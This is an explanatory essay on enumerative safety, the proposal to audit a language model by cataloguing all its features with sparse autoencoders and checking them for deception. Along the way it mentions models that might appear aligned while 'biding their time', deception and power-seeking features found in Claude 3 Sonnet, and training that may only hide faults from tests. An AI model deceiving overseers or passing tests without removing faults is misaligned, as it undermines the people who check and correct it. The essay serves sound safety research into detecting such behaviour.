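# Enumerative Safety: Can a Complete Catalogue of a Model's Features Show That It Is Aligned?

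## What are features, superposition and feature dictionaries?

Enumerative safety is a proposed method for checking whether an AI model is safe. Researchers would list all of the model's features, which are the properties the network represents, and then search the list for any connected with deception or dangerous goals. The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which rejects the strategy, credits this formulation to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023), of the AI company Anthropic, similarly hoped that a complete set of features would give researchers something to "enumerate over" and so let them make claims about everything a model might do. He also called the idea "vague, highly speculative". Researchers cannot read such a list directly off a network because of how networks store information.

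### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a list of numbers for the token, called its activations. In Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers at each of 36 layers, according to the company's technical report *Qwen-Scope* (2026). All the information that later layers use about the text passes through these numbers, but they have no labels showing what each one represents.

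In language models, a neuron (the unit that produces a single number) rarely stands for just one property. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page). Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A list of neurons would be easy to make, but an inspector could do little with it because few of the neurons would have a single meaning.

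Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked with directions instead. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a feature corresponds to a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result is close to "queen". Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the directions, and f₁, f₂ and so on for how strongly each feature is present. The linear representation hypothesis then holds that an activation h is approximately a weighted sum:

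h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Only this sum is linear. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the text, such as whether a passage is sarcastic.

The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and wrote with one of them in mind, roughly that a feature is a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They warned against committing to any definition too early. That advice is reasonable for a young science but awkward for enumerative safety, which depends on listing every feature.

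### Superposition

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if it lets their directions overlap a little, and this is superposition. A plane is enough to show how it works. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use an example with three features in two dimensions, whose directions have length 1 and stand at 120° to one another:

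w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

Reading a feature back from a stored point means multiplying the point's coordinates by those of the feature's direction and adding the results. A direction gives 1 when read against itself and −0.5 when read against either of the other two. This false signal is the interference. If feature 1 has value 1 and the others are absent, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, removes both false readings, so all three values are recovered exactly. The table works through this case and three with worse results.

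| Features present | Stored point | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 at 1 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Feature 1 at 1, feature 2 at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.346) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are equally present, each one's reading is half its true value. When one is much weaker, its reading vanishes. When all three are equally present, they cancel, and no method can distinguish the result from an activation with no features in it. So the arrangement works only if features seldom occur together. Most properties of text are present on at most one token in a hundred. If each of the three features is present at that rate, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 1% of the tokens where any of them is present.

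How accurately a feature can be recovered also depends on the method used to read it. Shi and colleagues store two features in opposite directions along a single line, so the activation is f₁ − f₂. When each feature is present on 1% of tokens, a ReLU reader recovers about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear reader recovers 50%, however rare the features become. A feature can therefore be stored quite accurately and still score poorly on a linear test.

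Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements without anyone designing them. They generated artificial data with 20 features and trained a small network to compress them into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When all the features were always present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more than five, at first in opposite pairs and later in other geometric patterns. A version without the ReLU never kept more than five. In another experiment, networks with 40 neurons learned to compute the absolute values of more than 40 features, so networks can use superposition to compute as well as to store features. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

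Large networks have far more room for superposition. In a plane, at least two of any three directions must overlap by 0.5 or more. For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound only requires the largest overlap to be at least about 0.015, and two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 0.016. Each false signal is then tiny, but they add up. If a hundred other features are present at equal strength, the error on any one reading is typically about 0.16. This is tolerable for most purposes, so a network gains from packing features in as long as only a small fraction of them are present at any moment.

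Superposition accounts for polysemantic neurons, since a feature whose direction spans many neurons affects the activation of each. It is not the only possible cause, however. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45° from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found a further cause when they tried to train networks without superposition, hoping that each neuron would then have one meaning. The neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one was allowed to be active at a time.

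They show why with a small calculation. Take a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two features. Bricken and colleagues gave up on redesigning the network and instead looked for the directions in an ordinary one after training.

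### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate network. Researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, save the activations from one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few items in a dictionary of directions. The SAE learns this dictionary from the activations alone, without a list of concepts from the researchers.

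For an activation x the computation runs as follows. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score by multiplying x with a set of learned weights and adding a learned constant. A ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and the scores that remain are the entries' activities, f₁, f₂ and so on. The decoder then multiplies each activity by that entry's learned direction, d₁, d₂ and so on, and adds everything up, together with a constant vector b:

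x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The result x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The other term is the sparsity penalty. Every active entry adds to it, and the number λ sets its weight. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each activity in the penalty by the length of its entry's direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions to match.

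Suppose each activation x has two numbers and a toy dictionary has four entries, each with a direction of length 1: French text (1, 0), legal language (0, 1), computer code (−1, 0) and poetry (0, −1). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction and subtracts 0.5. The constant b is zero, and λ is 1. A token from a French contract has the activation x = (4, 3).

The four scores are 3.5, 2.5, −4.5 and −3.5. The ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, leaving French text at 3.5 and legal language at 2.5, and the decoder returns (3.5, 2.5). The squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the penalty is 3.5 + 2.5 = 6, and the loss is 6.5. Activities of 4 and 3 would have reconstructed the activation perfectly, but the loss would have been 7. The penalty therefore pushes the SAE to underestimate the activity of every feature it detects.

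Later designs avoid much of this. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the two most common ones. A TopK SAE keeps the K highest scores and discards the rest, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps only the scores above a learned threshold, without changing them. Either could return 4 and 3 in the example.

Suppose the dictionary has room for a fifth entry, French legal text, with the direction (0.8, 0.6). The activation (4, 3) lies exactly along this direction. Using this entry alone, at an activity of 4.5, gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5, so the loss falls from 6.5 to 4.75. If French contracts are common enough in the data, training will favour the new entry, even though the model in this example represents only French and legal language and has no separate feature for the combination. The loss rewards short descriptions of the activations, and the shortest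 description may not match the model's own features.

### Dictionary entries and features of the model

Much of the literature, including the papers by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues, calls the entries of a dictionary "features". McDougall and colleagues call them "latents", to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features that researchers suppose the model has. This distinction is essential for enumerative safety because an inspector reads a list of entries, but the conclusion is supposed to hold for the features. An entry is only a candidate for a feature until further evidence shows that the model represents and uses the property in question.

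Bricken and colleagues collected such evidence for an entry that responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens on which the entry fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. When they removed the entry's contribution from the activations and ran the rest of the model, its predictions of Arabic text got worse, which means that the model had been using this direction. The neuron whose activity most resembled the entry's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, so nobody looking at single neurons would have found the entry. Another model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, had a dictionary with an entry that fired on nearly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91.

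This is about as good as the evidence for a single entry gets, and even here the entry only loosely matches a human concept. It doesn't fire on the Arabic prefix "al-", where another entry fires instead, and several more entries also help represent the script. Bricken and colleagues also say that they picked these examples because they were easy to analyse. Researchers rely on summary scores to evaluate whole dictionaries, and these scores can mislead. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and others trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values, and that these SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

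### Measuring a dictionary

Three quantities recur in descriptions of SAEs. One is sparsity, measured as the average number of entries active on a token and often written as L0. It is 2 for the French contract in the toy example, and it was below 300 in the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. A token's description is easier for a person to read when fewer entries are active.

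The variance explained measures how much of the activations the dictionary rebuilds:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations)

Variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation. Templeton and colleagues report at least 65%, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Allowing more active entries improves the reconstruction but lengthens the description. Variance explained is an average over all tokens, so it hardly changes if the dictionary misses a feature that is present on only one token in a million.

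Dead entries never fire and so describe nothing, which means that a dictionary's nominal size can considerably overstate its content. Templeton and colleagues counted an entry as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of their smallest dictionary was dead, and about 65% of their largest. This test cannot distinguish useless entries from very rare ones, since it would usually count an entry that fires once in 100 million tokens as dead. Researchers have since learned to prevent most dead entries. Before Templeton's work, Bricken and colleagues reset entries that were not firing during training, pointing them at activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly. *Qwen-Scope* later used an extra term in the loss, and almost all of its dictionaries had a negligible number of dead entries.

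### From toy models to public dictionaries

Elhage and colleagues' September 2022 paper on toy models named dictionary learning as one of three possible ways to deal with superposition, but nobody had yet shown that it would work on a language model. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to about the simplest model in which the problem could arise, a transformer (the standard design for language models) with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activations. Cunningham and colleagues had arrived at the same approach independently. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose SAEs over stronger algorithms for the same mathematical problem because they worried that the stronger ones might extract features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like a layer of the model, so it should have a similar ability to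 extract features.

Results from a one-layer model proved little about commercial systems, and the main open question was whether the method would scale. Templeton and colleagues answered it in May 2024 with dictionaries of up to 34 million entries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then in commercial use. Many entries were much more abstract than Arabic script. One for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on both descriptions and pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. The researchers also found entries for deception and power-seeking. They said that the set was incomplete and that they lacked rigorous ways to check whether it captured the model's computations. OpenAI researchers trained dictionaries on GPT-4 around the same time.

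Since then the work has spread to models that anyone can download. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists dictionaries for every layer of ten models, with roughly 16,000 or 262,000 entries each, and dictionaries of up to a million entries at four depths in each model. According to the announcement, the team has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, but released the suite in the hope that others would find it useful.

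Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* followed in 2026. It covers every layer of seven Qwen models, with 32,000 to 128,000 entries per dictionary and at most 50 or 100 active on any token. The Qwen team presents the dictionaries mainly as tools for developers. In one example, a model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese partway through. The team ranked the dictionary entries by how strongly they fired on that answer, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. A repair like this needs only one good entry, and it can work even if the other 60,000 or so are wrong or the dictionary has missed many features. Success at such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is nearly complete.

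Goodfire, an interpretability company, has released dictionaries for two of Meta's Llama models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. Individual researchers have added others for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Many of these are on Neuronpedia, a public website where visitors can search more than 50 million entries and other directions, see the texts on which each fires, and raise or lower them to change a model's behaviour. The site now hosts newer tools alongside SAEs. In May 2026 its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, and in November the site added 8.6 million plain neurons from nine models. Anthropic still develops SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June call them a valuable tool and introduce a new kind, the turn-averaged SAE. The models on Neuronpedia's list all have publicly downloadable weights,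 and the list includes no dictionary for Claude, Gemini or the GPT models behind ChatGPT.

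## How is a complete catalogue of features meant to show that a model is safe?

The term "enumerative safety" comes from Anthropic. In their September 2022 paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues credit Nelson Elhage with recognising the idea's potential importance and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, with articulating it further. That December, Nanda defined the term in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, a reference work for newcomers to the field, and labelled it "ambitious!" in brackets. Under this definition, researchers would understand every feature in a model and "check through all of these to look for undesirable behaviour", such as deception.

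### The claim that researchers want to make

Elhage and colleagues wanted reason to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Olah gave the general form of the claim: in every situation the model could be in, it will never deliberately do X. The claim has a universal quantifier ("in every situation"), so a single counterexample would refute it.

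Machine learning researchers rarely make such claims. As Olah points out in *Interpretability Dreams*, they normally measure average performance over some distribution of inputs, whereas safety depends on the worst case, including inputs unlike any that developers have tried. The word "deliberately" makes the claim slightly easier to establish, because honest mistakes don't count against it, but Olah did not know how to express the claim formally.

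Testing the model's outputs cannot establish a claim of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, so testers can only sample them. If a million randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 3 in a million. That still allows up to 3,000 failures over a billion conversations, and the bound does not apply to other kinds of prompts.

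A deceptive model is even harder to test, because it may behave badly only in situations that testers do not create. Nanda (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, thought it very plausible that developers would build a system that seems aligned and have no idea whether it was "just biding its time". Tests also become less informative when developers train against them. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist interpreted Anthropic's report on Claude 4 as describing how the company runs the same tests on many snapshots of a model and uses the results to guide its training. The report states no stopping rule, but nostalgebraist inferred that training continues until the model passes enough of the tests. If so, any model released this way will have passed enough tests, whether training removed a fault or only its symptoms in those tests.

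*Affirmative safety* (2024) uses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to argue for understanding. Seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman argued that this did not guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion.

### What a list of parts would add

A model can receive a practically endless range of inputs, but the same network processes all of them. In his talk, Olah compares a trained network to a compiled computer program, with features as its variables and weights as its code. An engineer who reads a program's complete source code and finds no instruction that opens a network connection can conclude, without running it, that the program will not send data over the network on any input. Enumerative safety is the hope of making the same kind of argument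 about a neural network.

A layer has too many possible activations to check them all. If it had only 100 features, each either present or absent, they could combine in about 10³⁰ ways, but a list of the features would have only 100 entries. An inspector who understood each feature, and the weights connecting it to others, would not have to examine every combination. This requires each feature to mean the same thing on every input. Elhage and colleagues noticed that their toy models often represented features that occur together at right angles to each other, which suggested a way of understanding a model on a narrow range of text. They doubted that descriptions limited to such a range would support claims about safety, which have to hold for every kind of input.

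They also hoped that a full list would catch "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Someone must already have a danger in mind to design a behavioural test for it or to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one chosen concept in the activations. Someone reading through every feature could find a danger that nobody had anticipated. Dario Amodei has expressed a related hope about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Developers can discover a jailbreak from the outside only by trying it, but looking inside the model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically.

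Olah also argues for starting with the parts because researchers who look for something in a network tend to find it. Vision models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, reliably contain detectors for dogs' heads. The layer before these detectors contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog's head so accurately that a probe will find a "dog detector" in the earlier layer, even if the model doesn't have one there. A probe for deception could mislead researchers in the same way.

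### Two versions of the check

The simplest check would be to confirm that the catalogue contains no feature for deceptive behaviour, but nearly every capable model would fail it, including honest ones. Elhage and colleagues mention this check in a footnote and say it isn't quite what they want, because they expected any model that needs to represent the world to represent unsavoury behaviour too. For example, a model cannot summarise a fraud trial or warn a user about a phishing email without some representation of deceit.

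Later results fit this expectation. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but wrote that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They thought that researchers should study when the features fire, and that a truly satisfactory analysis would probably require understanding the circuits they belong to. A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they produce a behaviour.

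Elhage and colleagues had proposed a check at this level. The difference between the two versions is easiest to see side by side:

- Naive version: the model has no feature that represents deception.
- Circuit-level version: no feature that represents deception takes part in circuits X, Y or Z.

Suppose models A and B have the same list of features, which includes deception. In model A, the deception feature affects only the model's descriptions of characters in stories. In model B, it also affects the model's reports to users about its own work. Both models fail the naive check, but only A could pass the circuit-level check.

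The circuit-level version is more sensible, but it requires much more than a list of features, because inspectors also need an accurate map of the connections between them. If two layers each had a dictionary of 34 million entries, the size of the largest that Templeton and colleagues trained, there would be more than a quadrillion possible connections between them, although most would presumably be too weak to matter. Someone must also decide which circuits must not involve deception. That weakens the hope of catching unknown unknowns, because inspectors would again need some idea of the danger before they started looking.

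### The premises of the argument

Without superposition, compiling the list would be much easier. As Elhage and colleagues explain, researchers could find one feature's direction, remove it from the activations, and look for the next direction in what was left. This procedure fails under superposition. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), removing the first direction sets every first coordinate to zero, which turns the other two into (0, 0.866) and (0, −0.866). These point in opposite directions, and neither is a direction that the model used. Researchers therefore have to look for all the directions together, as sparse autoencoders do.

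Even a successful search would be only part of the argument. To get from a dictionary to the conclusion that a model is safe, six premises have to hold:

1. The list can be made large enough. The model must have few enough features for researchers to train a dictionary with room for all of them. Very rare ones count too: Olah noted that many language models know who he is, although he guessed that his name comes up only once in a hundred million or a billion tokens.
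2. Nothing stays out of the list. A dictionary with enough room could still miss a feature. "How can we know that we've got everything?" Olah asked, with features in mind that are rarely active but make the model behave completely differently.
3. There is one correct list. If two dictionaries described the same activations equally well, and only one had an entry for deception, two inspectors could reach opposite verdicts about the same model. Olah thinks of a feature as a fundamental unit of the network's computation, but admits that he cannot properly define one.
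4. The reconstruction error is negligible. The model computes with its full activations, including whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild, so a danger could lie in the missing part.
5. The labels are correct. An inspector reads descriptions of the entries, and a wrong description can hide a dangerous feature or make a harmless one look dangerous.
6. The labels support a conclusion about behaviour. Even a complete and accurate list of what a model represents has to reveal what the model will do with it, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

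An auditor needs all six to show that a model is safe. But one correctly labelled entry may be enough to show that it is dangerous, even if the rest of the dictionary is incomplete or wrong, as long as the auditor can also show what the model does with that feature.

### Finding danger and excluding it

*Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) describes a model as safe if all of its features are safe and desirable for the task, and unsafe if any of them is harmful or has unknown behaviour. By this standard, a model with even one feature that nobody could interpret would count as unsafe.

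The two conclusions place very different demands on a dictionary. Suppose that five of a model's features are relevant to safety, and that the dictionary lists each with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Then:

probability that it lists at least one = 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

probability that it lists all five = 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

The same dictionary almost always lists at least one relevant feature but almost never lists all of them. Better coverage helps, but the chance of listing every relevant feature still falls as their number grows. If the dictionary lists each one with probability 0.99, it lists them all 95% of the time when there are five, but only 37% of the time when there are 100.

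These figures assume that the dictionary misses each feature independently, which is probably unrealistic. A dictionary that tends to miss rare features, for example, may miss several rare features connected with deception at once. In the extreme case, it lists either all five or none, and both probabilities are 60%.

How the features relate to the danger also matters. If each of the five could cause harm alone, the list must contain all five before it can show that the model is safe. If they all belong to one circuit for deceiving users, finding any of them could lead an inspector to the rest. The dictionary would miss the whole circuit only 1% of the time, assuming it misses each feature independently. Nanda offered another hopeful intuition in his 2024 talk. He suggested that the more important something is to a model, the more of the network it is likely to occupy, so goal-seeking should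 be reasonably prominent. He added that nobody had tested this.

A search that finds nothing is still evidence of safety. Suppose an inspector gives a 10% chance that a model has one dangerous feature and a 90% chance that it has none. The dictionary would list the feature with probability 0.6, and the inspector would be sure to recognise it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the feature exists falls to:

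(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.04

That more than halves the risk, but it falls far short of showing that the model will never deceive anyone. The calculation also depends on knowing how often the dictionary lists dangerous features, which can't be worked out from a few impressive examples. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises this objection to the work of Templeton and colleagues. It says it was unclear whether the method could find a feature that researchers had named in advance, or all the features in an area such as safety, and that the results gave ample evidence that the techniques of the time could not.

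### How speculative the proposal was

None of the researchers who proposed the strategy claimed to have made it work. Elhage and colleagues called the ability to list all features "a promising tool", but thought every approach to superposition they could see looked very difficult for modern language models. In his February 2023 talk, Olah described the aim as "very ambitious and wild and kind of crazy" and said the field was nowhere near achieving it. Three months later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, he gave it "a significant chance of not working". He worried most about superposition and was more optimistic about scaling the work to large models, partly because features seem to form families that researchers could study together.

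Nanda, who wrote the 2022 definition, has since moved away from the goal of understanding every feature. In 2024 he was sceptical that interpretability could provide proof-level guarantees, and saw it more as a source of additional evidence. By December 2025, when he gave the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, his team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing a complete understanding of models. It now favours work that serves concrete safety goals and that researchers can test on today's models.

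## How large would the catalogue have to be?

The first premise of enumerative safety is that researchers can train a dictionary large enough to include every feature. Nobody knows how many features a large language model has. Theory gives rough upper limits on how many its activations could represent, and experiments show which concepts a dictionary of a given size tends to include.

### How many features a layer could store

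Elhage and colleagues borrowed a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a much shorter one when most numbers in the long list are zero. Here the long list gives the strength of each of the model's n features, at most k of which are present at once. The short list is an activation with m numbers. Recovery requires

m ≥ C × k × ln(n/k)

where C is a constant that depends on the details. If k stayed fixed, n could grow exponentially with m. But a model with more features will usually have more of them present at any moment. If each feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, about pn of them are present at once. Putting k = pn into the formula gives

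n ≤ m ÷ (C × p × ln(1/p))

so for a given p the limit grows only in proportion to m. Take m = 4,096, as in Qwen3-8B, and C = 1. If each feature is present on one token in 100,000, ln(1/p) is about 11.5, and the limit is 4,096 ÷ (0.00001 × 11.5), or about 36 million features. Rarer features take up less room, so more of them fit:

| Each feature is present on | Upper limit on features | Features present at once |
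|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1,000 | 590,000 | 590 |
| 1 token in 100,000 | 36 million | 360 |
| 1 token in 1 million | 300 million | 300 |
| 1 token in 1 billion | 200 billion | 200 |

These figures are loose, because they all halve if C is 2 and because a real model has both common and rare features. The limit also depends on how the features are read. According to Shi and colleagues, reading back every combination of features with a single linear map requires a width nearly quadratic in the number present at once. A width of 4,096 therefore allows about 64 at once (64² = 4,096), or 6.4 million features in total if each is present on one token in 100,000. An SAE's encoder adds a simple nonlinearity, so its limit is probably between 6.4 million and 36 million.

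### How many features a layer could compute

A model also has to compute its features from earlier ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which every feature is either present or absent, and a layer must compute whether both features in each pair are present. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious design has one neuron per pair.

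Their design needs far fewer neurons. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and fires if at least two of them are present. The next layer checks for a given pair by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. Other pairs can also make these neurons fire, but few features are present at once, so this is rare and averaging keeps the error small. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 features need about 1,000^(2/3) = 100 neurons. Hänni and colleagues extended the design to deep networks, where layers of d neurons can imitate a logical circuit about d^1.5 wide. With 4,096 neurons per layer, the circuit could be about 262,000 wide. The proofs apply to on-off features and very large networks, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

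Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit in the other direction, most simply by counting. Suppose a layer's weights can be set to rearrange F features into any order. Specifying one of the F! possible orders takes about F × log₂F bits. A layer that connects n neurons to n others has n² weights to hold those bits, so F can grow no faster than about n²/log n. With 4,096 neurons and 16 bits per weight, the layer can hold 268 million bits, enough for about 11 million features. Adler and Shavit proved similar limits for computations on pairs of features and for networks that sometimes make mistakes.

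A catalogue of one layer's activations could still need more than 11 million entries, because the activations also carry features that earlier layers computed, and because features that follow a regular pattern take fewer bits to specify than arbitrary ones. The result is still good news for enumerative safety. Researchers previously had no evidence against the number of features being exponential in the number of neurons, which would have made a complete list hopeless. The limit suggests that the number of features a model computes grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, though that could still mean many billions of features for today's largest models.

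### Which concepts the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries included

The best evidence on completeness comes from the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Their nominal sizes differ by a factor of 32, but the numbers of alive entries differ by a factor of only about 11:

| Entries | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
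| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

To test whether a dictionary had an entry for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five entries that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each, and a person judged whether any of them singled out the concept. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman did not count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did.

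Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. The researchers found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. The test may understate coverage a little, since it would miss an entry that ranked sixth or lower or had a poor explanation, but that seems unlikely to account for the missing 40%.

They then looked at what determined whether a concept had an entry. They took 100 to 200 concepts with unambiguous one-word names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had an entry, while rarely mentioned ones did not. The other categories showed the same pattern, with roughly the same frequency threshold.

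The threshold fell as the dictionary grew. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive entries. For the largest dictionary, that means a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive entries, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided. They speculated that this might be linked to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as common as the first. If concepts follow this law, an SAE that learned them in order of frequency would produce such a threshold.

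The SAE's training text closely resembled the model's, so the test could not show whether the rule depends on a concept's frequency in the SAE's text or in the model's. If it depends on the SAE's text, researchers could easily fill particular gaps in the catalogue by adding text on the subjects that worry them, but they would have to know those subjects in advance. The rule is also based entirely on things with one-word names. A concept like hiding a mistake from a user has no single word to count, so its frequency is much harder to estimate.

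### The cost of finding a very rare concept

Templeton and colleagues noted that, by this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion alive entries. Estimating the resources this would take requires a few assumptions.

Suppose that each activation has 4,096 numbers and that the dictionary has a billion entries, none of them dead. Each entry needs 4,096 encoder weights and a direction of 4,096 numbers, so the dictionary has about 8.2 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as Qwen3-8B. This dictionary covers only one layer, and dictionaries for all 36 layers would have nearly 300 trillion parameters.

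If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data must also grow in proportion to the number of entries. At 1,000 examples per concept, a billion entries would take a trillion tokens. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Collecting a trillion on the same hardware would take about 333 nights.

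The usual estimate for training is six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to about 5 × 10²⁵ operations here. Training a trillion-parameter language model on 8 trillion tokens would take about as many, if the model used every parameter on every token. Good engineering could reduce this number considerably, since the decoder needs only the directions of the few active entries. A large company could probably afford this for one layer. But a concept ten times rarer requires about ten times as many entries and ten times as much data, and so about a hundred times as many operations.

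### What researchers gain from larger dictionaries

Researchers use scaling laws to predict how an SAE will improve with more computing power. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell approximately as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power reduced it by about the same proportion. As computing power increased, the best number of dictionary entries grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They used the loss to measure the quality of a dictionary, but had little confidence that it was the best measure.

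Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of the entries were dead (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). In their experiments on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to settle grew as the number of entries to the power 0.65. If 40 billion tokens were enough for 16 million entries, a billion entries would need about 590 billion by this rule, compared with 2.5 trillion if data grew in proportion. Gao and colleagues point out that the number of tokens cannot keep growing more slowly than the number of entries indefinitely, because each entry would learn from fewer and fewer tokens.

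They also fitted a formula for the reconstruction error as a share of the activations' variance. With 32 active entries per token, their coefficients give approximately

error = 0.20 + 1.49 × n^(−0.163)

for a dictionary with n entries. The error is 0.30 at 16 million entries. If the formula holds far beyond the sizes they tested, it falls to 0.25 at a billion and 0.22 at a trillion. Halving the part that depends on n takes about 70 times as many entries, and no number of entries removes the 0.20. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or plain noise, that an SAE cannot model.

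A smooth curve like this cannot show how many features are still missing, because very rare ones hardly affect an average. A low error also doesn't prove that the entries are the right ones, since a complete list can still be useless. Gao and colleagues note, for example, that an SAE with unlimited entries could reconstruct everything with one active entry per token by giving every activation its own entry.

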